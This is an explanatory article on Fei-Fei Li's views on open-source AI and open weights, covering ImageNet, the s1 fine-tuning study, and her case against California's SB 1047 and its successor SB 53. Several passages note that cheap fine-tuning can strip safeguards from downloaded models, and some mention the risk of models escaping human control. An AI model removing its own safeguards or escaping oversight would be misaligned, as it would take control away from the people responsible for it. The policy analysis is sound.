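# Fei-Fei Li's views on open-source AI and open model weights

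## What open models are and why university researchers use them

Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford University computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that interprets images. She led the ImageNet project, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers around the world used to train and compare their programs, and she is the founding co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional space. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $8.2 billion, according to Oreskovic's *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026). The deal closed in November and Li became AMD's chief scientist, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

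Since 2024, Li has argued that AI rules should leave room for models that anyone can download. She does not think every company has to release its models. Asked about this at an event for startup founders in June 2025, she said she was "not religious" about it and that the choice depended on a company's business strategy, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. But she wanted the law to protect those who do release their work. She said open-source efforts in universities and companies mattered so much to startups and the public sector that they "shouldn't be penalized". Much of her case is based on how university researchers work and what they can and cannot do with different kinds of model.

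### Kinds of release

A current AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning typically costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. A fine-tuned model is one kind of derivative model, which is any model made by copying or altering another.

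The owner of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders send the model requests through the owner's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, involves more than open weights. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires the weights, the full code, and either the training data or a description of the data detailed enough for others to build a substantially similar system. Few large language models meet that definition.

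| Kind of release | Run | Alter | Inspect | Reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Only through the owner's service | Only where the owner offers fine-tuning, and on its terms | Outputs, plus whatever the owner discloses | No |
| Open-weight model | Yes, on one's own machines | Yes | Weights and inner workings, but often not the training data | Usually not |
| Open-source AI (strict sense) | Yes, on one's own machines | Yes | Weights, code, and the data or a full account of it | In principle, given enough computing power |

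Licences make the second and third rows hard to tell apart. Meta lets people download its Llama models and calls them open source, but its licence forbids some uses and it has not disclosed the source of its training data. Li uses the term in the same loose way. In June 2025, she gave Meta as her example of an open-source company. Her calls to protect open source therefore have to be read as covering open-weight models too.

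The features that make open weights useful also create the main worry about misuse, because a developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model, for instance by fine-tuning it.

### ImageNet as a shared resource

Li began by sharing data. When she was a young professor at Princeton in 2007, computer vision programs did badly on pictures they had not been trained on, and researchers had few images for training. She and her students decided to collect pictures from the internet on a scale that nobody in the field had tried.

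Labelling the images was the hard part. In December 2025 Li told the podcast host Ferriss, in *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI*, that she had first tried hiring Princeton undergraduates, who were expensive and would have taken far too long. Her group turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a new online marketplace where people did small tasks for pay. Workers had to pass a quiz before starting, and the researchers mixed in pictures whose correct labels they already knew, to catch anyone who was guessing. The project narrowed billions of candidate images to about 15 million, in some 22,000 categories.

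The group gave the collection to the whole research community and, from 2010, ran a yearly contest on part of it. Everyone had the same training images, the organisers released a fresh test set each year, and anyone could enter. In the first couple of years, Li recalled in The Singju Post, the programs got around 30% of the test wrong. Then in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, with an error rate of 15.3%. The next best entry stood at 26.2%. (The contest counted an answer as wrong only if the correct label was missing from a program's five best guesses.)

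Li concludes from this that the advance needed several ingredients at once. The type of network dated from the 1980s, and it succeeded when the Toronto team combined it with a large dataset and two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Li counts ImageNet as a third of the achievement. She also draws a lesson about credit, telling Ferriss that histories of science dwell too much on single geniuses and tracing her own idea to the psychologist Irving Biederman's work on how many objects young children learn to recognise.

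The history of ImageNet supports sharing, because the people who made the most of the dataset had not built it, and Li's group could hardly have identified them in advance. It is a weaker argument for releasing models. A collection of labelled photographs does very little until someone trains a program on it, whereas a downloaded model works immediately for whatever purpose its user has in mind. Costs have also risen since 2012, when a university team could reach the front of the field with two graphics chips.

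### The computing gap and the National AI Research Resource

By 2025 Li was telling students that this was no longer possible. At the June event, she told a prospective doctoral student that academia "no longer has most of the AI resources" and that companies could move much faster on many problems because they had better computing, better data and larger teams. According to The Singju Post's transcript, she advised the student to avoid those problems and choose questions that depend less on the number of chips, such as the use of AI in other sciences, the theory of why models behave as they do, or learning from small amounts of data.

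Open weights close part of the gap because a laboratory that downloads them can skip pretraining, the initial training on an enormous body of text, which is usually the most expensive stage of building a language model. The laboratory still needs chips to run and fine-tune the model, which is why Li has also campaigned for public computing. In 2020 she and John Etchemendy, HAI's other co-director, called for a national research cloud that would give academics access to computing power and data. Congress then ordered a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and Li served on it. In its final report, in January 2023, the task force estimated that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, opened a pilot of the NAIRR a year later.

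The programme is moving out of its pilot phase, though on a modest budget. UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* announced in September 2026 that the NSF had awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with a partner in Texas. The centre will build a single national portal, train and support users, and coordinate the companies, agencies and universities that supply the computing. The award is not comparable with the task force's $2.6 billion, which included the computing itself. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that a separate NSF programme puts $100 million into regional computing hubs, starting with ten.

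By November the university was spelling out NAIRR differently, as the "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing" (Hoke, 2026, *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. That may be why the new name omits "artificial intelligence".

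### What a university group did with an open-weight model: s1

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a January 2025 paper that Li co-authored, shows in detail what researchers can do with a downloaded model. OpenAI had recently shown with its closed model o1 that a language model solves harder problems if it reasons at length before answering, but had not published the method. Li and her co-authors looked for the simplest way to get the same effect. She is fifth of the ten authors, all from Stanford or the University of Washington, so the paper's claims should not be attributed to her alone.

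The group started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights that the Chinese company Alibaba had released for download. The researchers gathered 59,029 questions, more than half of them from one existing collection of mathematics problems. They added some of their own, including 182 from Stanford's doctoral examinations in probability. For each question, they had Gemini Flash Thinking, a closed Google model, write a chain of reasoning and an answer.

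The researchers then removed badly formatted items from the pool, along with every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They sampled the rest across 50 subject areas, favoring long chains of reasoning, which left 1,000 examples. Only 53.6% of these had correct answers by the group's own grading. The researchers kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning more than the solutions.

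Fine-tuning on those examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, Nvidia chips made for data centres, or about 7 chip-hours. The paper gives no price, but at an assumed rental rate of $2 to $4 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $14 to $28. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and brought no clear improvement. Fine-tuning at this price is just as affordable for someone who wants to strip a model of its safeguards.

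The other half of the method, which the researchers call budget forcing, controls how long the model reasons while answering a question. The model produces a special marker when it has finished reasoning. To shorten the reasoning, the researchers inserted the marker early. To lengthen it, they blocked the marker and added the word "Wait", after which the model kept reasoning and sometimes caught its own mistake. In one example, it counted two r's in "raspberry", then counted again after the "Wait" and found three.

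The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 56.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The original Qwen model scored 26.7%, and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, scored 44.6%. On a set of 500 competition problems, s1-32B scored 93.0%, compared with 84.0% for Qwen and 85.5% for o1-preview. It did less well in science, scoring 59.6% on 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. That was ten points better than Qwen but well below o1-preview's 73.3%. The full o1 and the open-weight r1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, beat s1-32B on all three tests. These results date from early 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

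The mathematics examination has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, but going from 8 correct answers to 17 is still a large gain. Budget forcing contributed only two of those answers, raising the fine-tuned model's score from 15 to 17. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the apparent link between longer reasoning and better scores comes largely from cutting the model off early, which lowers its scores. Models like r1, by contrast, learn in training to reason for longer and exceed their earlier best scores. This criticism doesn't affect the gain from fine-tuning, which is what matters for the argument about open weights.

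Because the group had the weights, it could retrain the model, intervene in the middle of its reasoning, and publish the result for others to build on. Customers of a closed service need the owner's permission for each of these. Muennighoff and colleagues released their weights, code and reasoning examples, and describe s1-32B as fully open. It falls short of the strict definition because Alibaba has not published the data it used to train Qwen, so an outsider can repeat the group's seven chip-hours of training but not Qwen's original training.

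That earlier work is also the largest cost missing from the $14 to $28. The researchers' explanation for their result is that Qwen's pretraining, on trillions of words and word fragments, had already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples only activated an ability it had. If so, most of the value in s1-32B came from training that Alibaba paid for. The figure also excludes the cost of the closed models used to make the dataset. Gemini wrote the reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded answers and sorted questions by subject. The researchers' time, their many comparison runs, and the Stanford computing cluster on which they did part of the work are not included either.

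The group was able to replace Gemini in a follow-up version, s1.1, by taking the reasoning examples from DeepSeek's r1, and it reports that s1.1 performs better than the original. The experiment showed no similar way to avoid relying on Qwen. Research of this kind still needs someone to pay for a strong base model and choose to publish its weights.

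## Li's case against California's SB 1047 and the replies, 2024

Li argued in the magazine Fortune on 6 August 2024 that a California bill, SB 1047, threatened universities' access to open models (*‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, 2024). State senator Scott Wiener had written the bill to prevent catastrophes involving the most expensive AI models.

Li was writing about the July version of the bill. The legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* shows that the Assembly amended it on 3 July and again on 19 and 22 August. The legislature passed a somewhat milder text on 28 and 29 August, and some of her claims fit one version better than the other.

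### What the bill required

The bill regulated the developers of "covered models". According to the law firm Orrick's (2024) summary of the July definition, a model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. No publicly disclosed model had yet crossed the computing threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ further operations created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. In August the legislature added that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million.

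Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that set out its tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists three main critical harms:

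- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a human did it.

Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

The August amendments softened the standard of conduct. The July version required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final text required "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law. It also replaced a certificate signed under penalty of perjury with a statement of compliance.

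### Liability for other people's misuse

Li objected that when someone misused a model, the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer of that model". She argued that developers, especially "budding coders and entrepreneurs", cannot predict every use of their models, so they would become defensive and build less.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who favoured the bill, replied in an open letter that it covered only a few extreme harms and did not require anyone to predict every use. Even for those harms, he wrote, the bill required "reasonable safeguards", not complete prevention. He also pointed out that a company that can spend $100 million on a training run is hardly "little tech", Li's term for the smaller firms she thought the bill would hurt.

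Marcus was right about the coders and entrepreneurs, who had no safety duties under the bill unless they spent on that scale. Li had a better case about the original developer. The attorney general could sue a company over harm that somebody else did with its model, but only if the company had broken one of its duties and releasing the model had materially enabled the harm. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This confined the bill largely to marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

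The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the developer could owe up to $10 million for a first violation, plus possible damages. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), by the AI-risk campaign nonprofit Future of Life Institute, explained that a court could also step in before any harm occurred, for example by ordering a developer to fix a serious vulnerability.

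### The kill switch

Li used her strongest language about the shutdown requirement, which critics called a kill switch. She wrote that programmers would hesitate to collaborate if they feared that "the programs they download and build on will be deleted". She predicted that the requirement would "devastate the open-source community".

The shutdown duty did not reach that far. Seven weeks before Li's essay, *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, explained that developers needed to be able to shut down only models "they themselves control". The bill's wording was looser at that stage, because in the committee's summary the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied to derivative models but not to the covered model. Still, the bill classed an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the duty did not cover a copy on a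 university's own machines. The August text applied the phrase to both covered models and derivatives.

Marcus made this point to Li, as did Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In his 15 August reply to her in Fortune, *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), Bengio wrote that the bill's authors had designed the exception so that open-source developers could comply.

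Li's fear of deletion may have come from another provision. According to Orrick, the attorney general could, in special cases, ask a court to order the modification, shutdown or deletion of models that developers controlled. Such an order might have removed a model from its owner's servers, and perhaps from its download page, but it would not have affected the copies that researchers already had.

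### Duties for copies that a developer cannot control

A company that published its weights did not have to shut down other people's copies, but it did have to consider what people might do with them. That requirement supports Li's worry about open models much better than the kill switch does. In the final text, a company's duties on cybersecurity, shutdown and incident reporting extended only to derivatives "controlled by the developer." Those words do not appear in the duty to take reasonable care that derivatives cause no critical harm, or in the ban on releasing a model when it or a derivative poses an unreasonable risk. The company's tests also had to address changes that others might make after training, including the removal of safeguards.

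In June, the Assembly committee backed the bill but doubted that developers could meet one of its requirements. The original developer would be responsible for the safety of any copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3×10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing needed to make a covered model in the first place. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words and word fragments). GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, according to a leak that the committee treated with caution. A developer would thus have been responsible for its model even after far more fine-tuning than it takes to change the model's behaviour. The committee's answer was to let regulators adjust the computing thresholds from 2027.

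In late July, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, examined what this would mean for Meta. The company had just released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took 3.8×10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. Its next generation could easily exceed that threshold. If Meta had to give assurances about copies whose safeguards other people had removed, its only safe option might be not to release the weights. The article also argued that a court probably wouldn't let Meta weigh a model's benefits, such as its use in defending against cyberattacks, against the damage it did. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that any company SB 1047 stopped "should have been stopped".

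The change to "reasonable care" in August reduced this problem but did not remove it. A court would have considered how good a developer's safety protocol and testing were, and how they compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company could probably have released its weights if careful tests, including attempts to strip out the safeguards, had found little added danger, but it could not have done so if a stripped copy would seriously help someone planning a mass-casualty attack.

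Bengio accepted that consequence. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it was good in all circumstances, and he wrote that compliance would not be a "trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This violated the developer's terms of use, but nobody could withdraw the model. The example illustrates the problem of recall, but SB 1047 would not have covered that harm. He wanted a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to decide how much risk was acceptable.

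In her essay, Li did not say whether any model could be too dangerous to release, or what a developer should do if it found that its model was. Marcus complained that she offered no concrete proposal for dealing with weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks. Li did offer to work with Wiener on a different law.

### A student who fine-tunes a downloaded model

Li's co-authors fine-tuned Qwen for s1 in 7 chip-hours. At the chips' top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to about 2.5×10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of the bill's fine-tuning threshold. If a Stanford student downloaded a covered model, one that cost more than $100 million to train, and fine-tuned it the same way, the model would probably be larger and need more computing, but the total would still be far below the threshold.

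The student would have no obligations under the bill's safety rules. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August version, confirms that a person who uses less than $10 million of computing to fine-tune a model is not a developer and has no obligations. If the student used the model to hurt someone, other laws would apply. The original developer also could not use its licence to pass its own liability on to the student, because the final text made such terms void.

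The original developer's position depends on how much computing the student used. Under the final text, the duties fall as follows.

| Fine-tuning | What the student owes | What the original developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or less | Nothing | Care over its own model, including tests of how others might modify it |
| More than $10 million, but less than 3×10²⁵ operations | Nothing | The same, plus reasonable care that the student's copy, as a derivative, causes no critical harm |
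| More than $10 million and at least 3×10²⁵ operations | All the duties of a developer, including shutdown of copies under the student's control | Care over its own model, including tests of whether others could use it to create a dangerous new one |

The student would therefore not have become a developer just by spending more than $10 million. Understanding AI estimated the price of 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million in 2024, so 3×10²⁵ would have cost about $30 million. The July version had only the computing threshold. Adding the $10 million condition made no difference to who became a developer at 2024 prices, but it would have exempted more people as computing got cheaper.

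The top row of the table depends on how the bill defines a derivative. Read literally, the final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that can strip a model's safeguards. Commentators read the definition differently. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, treated everything below the computing threshold as a derivative, while the law blog Inside Global Tech took that threshold as a minimum for derivatives, although the text makes it a maximum. The wording looks like a mistake. It would have given the original developer little protection anyway, since a court could still find that the covered model itself had materially enabled the harm.

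### Universities and the cost threshold

Li predicted that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI". She argued that students learn by studying open-weight models, and that universities, already short of data and computing, would suffer most if they lost access to them. Bengio and Marcus answered that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million. That threshold meant the bill would not regulate ordinary academic work, but Li was also worried about universities losing access to models, which could happen even if the rules bound only the companies that made them. How much universities would have lost depends on how many companies would have withheld their weights. The models universities were using in 2024 were all below the threshold, so any loss would have involved later, larger models.

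The bill also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster of the kind Li had wanted for years. Wiener intended it for researchers, startups and community groups, but the plan depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget. In her essay, Li called for more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute.

She also called the threshold arbitrary and warned that if public investment in AI grew, academic models would one day cross it. She described the test as a certain amount of computing "or" a cost of $100 million, but the July text required both. Few universities could have come close to the threshold. A single $100 million training run would have used almost a quarter of a year's budget for the entire National AI Research Resource, even at the task force's estimate of $2.6 billion over six years. Even if its model crossed the threshold, a public university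 might have been exempt, because the bill's definition of a "person" who can be a developer ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". Stanford, which is private, would not have been exempt on that ground.

Li had a stronger case when she called the number arbitrary. The Assembly committee conceded that models above 10²⁶ operations might turn out to be harmless and that a model trained with a tenth of that might one day be dangerous. The European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10²⁵. From 2027, regulators could have changed California's computing threshold, but not the $100 million figure. Understanding AI pointed out that if developers kept learning to train better models for less money, increasingly powerful models would fall outside the bill. A law aimed at dangerous capabilities needs a measure that developers can check before training starts. Cost is easy to check, but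 it is a poor predictor of what the finished model can do.

### Bias and deepfakes

The bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, which Li found most alarming. Marcus saw the narrow focus on severe harms as a virtue because it kept the burden on developers small. California's legislature addressed deepfakes in separate bills that year, several of which became law. The omission would count against SB 1047 only if one law had to cover every harm from AI. Adding bias and deepfakes would also have regulated many more developers, including the small ones Li wanted to protect.

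### Congress, Li's investors and the veto

On 16 August Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a statement calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She referred readers to Li and repeated the warning in Li's essay that the bill would harm American AI. A day earlier, eight other House Democrats from California had written to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill.

The journalist Garrison Lovely questioned Li's independence in the Jacobin article *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024). Li's startup, World Labs, had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against SB 1047. Fortune's author note described Li only as a computer scientist, and her essay did not mention the company or its investors. Fortune did disclose that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's reply.

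Readers should have known about the investment, especially once politicians began to cite Li as an academic authority. It gave her a financial tie to an opponent of the bill and a reason to see AI regulation as a startup founder would. But that does not show that the tie shaped her opinion. She had shared ImageNet and campaigned for public computing long before World Labs existed, and her essay follows naturally from both. The investment also does not determine whether her claims were correct. Based on what the bill's text required, her kill-switch claim was wrong, but her worry about derivative models holds up.

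Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. These objections are close to Li's complaint about an arbitrary threshold, but his reasons did not include her warnings about open-source development.

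After vetoing the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group to draft a new framework for the most powerful models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and Li became one of its leaders.

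## Li's proposals for AI rules and public research from 2025

In February 2025, while the governor's working group was drafting its report, Li published an essay in the Financial Times, "Now more than ever, AI needs a governance framework". It came out the week before the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris. TechCrunch's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on science* (2025) reported the essay's three principles.

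Li's first principle was that policy should rest on "science, not science fiction". She wanted lawmakers to address AI as it is now and set aside visions of "utopia or apocalypse". Chatbots, she wrote, "are not forms of intelligence with intentions, free will or consciousness", according to a copy of TechCrunch's article on the blog Kowatek. Her second principle was that policy should be "pragmatic, rather than ideological", encouraging innovation while minimizing unintended consequences.

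Third, Li asked for policies that empower "the entire AI ecosystem", including open-source communities and universities. She called open access to "AI models and computational tools" crucial and argued that restricting it would slow innovation, above all for academic researchers, who have fewer resources than companies. In follow-up remarks quoted in Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers not to let sci-fi sensationalism shape*, she warned that curiosity-driven research and open-source work would suffer if "only a handful of companies" held the resources. Neither her request, as stated, nor her essay against SB 1047 makes an exception for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

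### The California report

Li led the governor's working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and revised it after public comment, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 June. It has 23 authors, so its conclusions are not Li's alone. Bengio, who had argued against her over SB 1047, reviewed the draft. Most of the California report's account of AI's abilities and risks comes from an international report that he had led.

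The report takes no position on any bill. It draws principles from the history of other technologies, mainly the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, then paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. Oil companies predicted global warming fairly accurately while telling the public that the science was uncertain. The report does not accuse AI companies of doing the same. It concludes that a company often knows most about the dangers of its own product, and that governments need ways to get that information and check it, an approach it calls "trust but verify".

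The report is more open to risks that nobody has yet observed than Li's essay was four months earlier. Its authors count forecasts, simulations and historical comparison as evidence, and point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They describe the evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks and for loss of control over AI systems as unclear but growing. In the final version, they added several paragraphs on developments since the draft, including OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. They say they are uncertain whether the people who fear the most extreme outcomes are right, but write that if they are, the costs of inaction are "extremely high".

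This does not directly contradict Li's first principle, since a person can deny that chatbots have intentions and still plan for someone misusing them. But a lawmaker who read only her essay might have dismissed loss of control as far-fetched, whereas the report she led recommends studying it.

Its recommendations start with disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. The average was 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models once in use. The authors want companies to publish more about:

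- where their training data comes from;
- how they manage safety risks;
- how they protect unreleased weights from theft;
- what tests they run before release, and how independent the testers are;
- how people use the finished model.

The report also calls for outsiders to test the models. Many companies' terms of service let them ban or even sue researchers who probe for safety flaws, so the report recommends a "safe harbor" that legally protects good-faith testing. It suggests that lawmakers consider whistleblower protections for employees who report a breach of their company's own safety policy, since releasing a model against that policy may break no law. It also proposes an incident reporting system, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, which would start with a narrow list of harms and widen as officials learned from the reports.

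The authors were wary of thresholds based only on the computing power used in training. They shared others' doubts about SB 1047's threshold and added that training compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. They accepted it at most as a first filter. They also advised against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models.

Only one paragraph deals directly with open models. In it, the authors say that open models benefit innovation, competition, privacy and science, but may be easier for malicious users to misuse. They also distinguish openness from transparency, although developers of open-weight models scored better on the index on average. Elsewhere they suggest collecting download figures from the sites that host models, because a developer often cannot tell who is using its weights. In a footnote they say that lawmakers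 may want different duties for a model's original developer and for someone who modifies it. Li's case against SB 1047 had been strongest on this issue, but the authors do not say there how to divide the duties.

The report does little to advance Li's own proposals. Many comments on the draft discussed open models, and several asked for public research money, but the authors listed both subjects as outside their remit.

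### How SB 53 used the report

In 2025 Wiener had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. A month after the report came out, he amended the bill to incorporate the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. SB 53 opens by crediting the working group with "sound principles", and several of the bill's findings repeat the report almost word for word.

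The law applies to a "frontier developer", someone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliated companies. The report had advised against both kinds of threshold, but here each partly makes up for the other's weakness. The revenue test exempts startups from the heavier duties, and the computing test excludes big companies that only experiment with AI.

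A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses, but they too must report serious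 incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 has no separate rules for open-weight models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so a company that posts weights for download must publish the same report as one that sells access. After that, the company has no duty to shut down other people's copies or to take care that derivatives cause no harm. The law also doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model. The closest it comes to a limit is holding a company to its own framework. If Meta, for example, promised not to release weights above a certain level of risk and then released them anyway, it would break the law, but a company that had made no such promise could release them.

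The rules are simpler than SB 1047's for the Stanford student who fine-tunes a downloaded model. A person becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10²⁶ operations themselves, and the original developer's computing does not count towards the student's total.

The two measures differ most in what happens after a release. SB 53 has a maximum civil penalty of $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The earlier bill had a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA's database of AI laws.

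| | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models and derivatives it controls | No requirement |
| Liability | Penalties linked to training cost when a developer's breach leads to harm, including harm through misuse | Up to $1 million for breaking the law's own duties; nothing specific on misuse by others |
| Thresholds | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; separate test for fine-tuning | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
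| Reporting | Incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours; yearly outside audit | Incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

SB 53 avoids Li's objections about the kill switch, liability for other people's misuse, and derivatives. Her complaint that the threshold is arbitrary still applies, because the law keeps the same number of operations and drops the cost test. If computing became cheap enough for a university to cross that threshold, a rich private one like Stanford, which takes in billions of dollars a year, might even count as a large developer. The law also does nothing about bias or deepfakes. It revives the plan for CalCompute, again only if the legislature funds it, with a report due by 1 January 2027.

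Groups that campaign for AI safety backed the law. An analysis by the California Legislature names Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as its sponsors. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047, so they accepted a weaker law the second time. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists a kill switch and third-party audits among the provisions of earlier proposals that the law omits. In its *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure by AI companies, had welcomed the California report as a positive step.

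SB 53 gave those groups a legal requirement that companies publish plans they had previously published by choice, along with penalties for misleading the public. They did not get the legal standard of conduct in SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the legislature says that safety will partly depend on it. The law also omits the protection for outside testers that the report recommended.

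Li does not appear to have said publicly whether she supports SB 53. The report did not endorse any bill, so her part in it is not an endorsement of the law.

### The retreat from open science

A month after Newsom signed the law, Li and three Stanford colleagues, John Etchemendy, James Landay and Christopher Manning, argued that the "tide of openness in AI is receding" as companies withhold more of their research. Their Stanford HAI essay, *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), cites Meta's deep cuts to its research laboratory FAIR, Google DeepMind's six-month delays on publishing some papers, and the preference of OpenAI and other laboratories for blog posts over peer-reviewed work.

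The evidence is stronger for publication than for weights. The essay calls OpenAI "ClosedAI", but the company had released two open-weight language models in August 2025, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were regularly releasing theirs. A laboratory can release a model's weights and keep its methods secret. The release helps groups like the one behind s1, but the secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to learn how to build the next model.

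The four authors also describe a "market failure" in training researchers. They point to reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers $100 million or more, and say universities lack the computing, data and software engineers to teach students how to build large models. Large offers to a few top researchers are weak evidence of a general shortage. The point about teaching is stronger, because students can hardly learn to run large training projects at universities that don't have any.

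As a remedy, they propose that universities create open datasets and open models themselves. Under what they call "team science", research centres in several countries would share leadership, computing, data, models and staff, and employ professional engineers alongside academics. In December 2025 Li and seven Stanford colleagues urged the federal government to support the same approach, according to her page on Stanford HAI's website.

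The essay's history of AI shows how much industry work universities would have to replace. The open tools it praises include PyTorch and TensorFlow, which came from Meta and Google. It also lists the Alpaca dataset, which a Stanford group made with the help of an OpenAI model and used to fine-tune a Meta model.

### Li's calls for public money and computing in 2026

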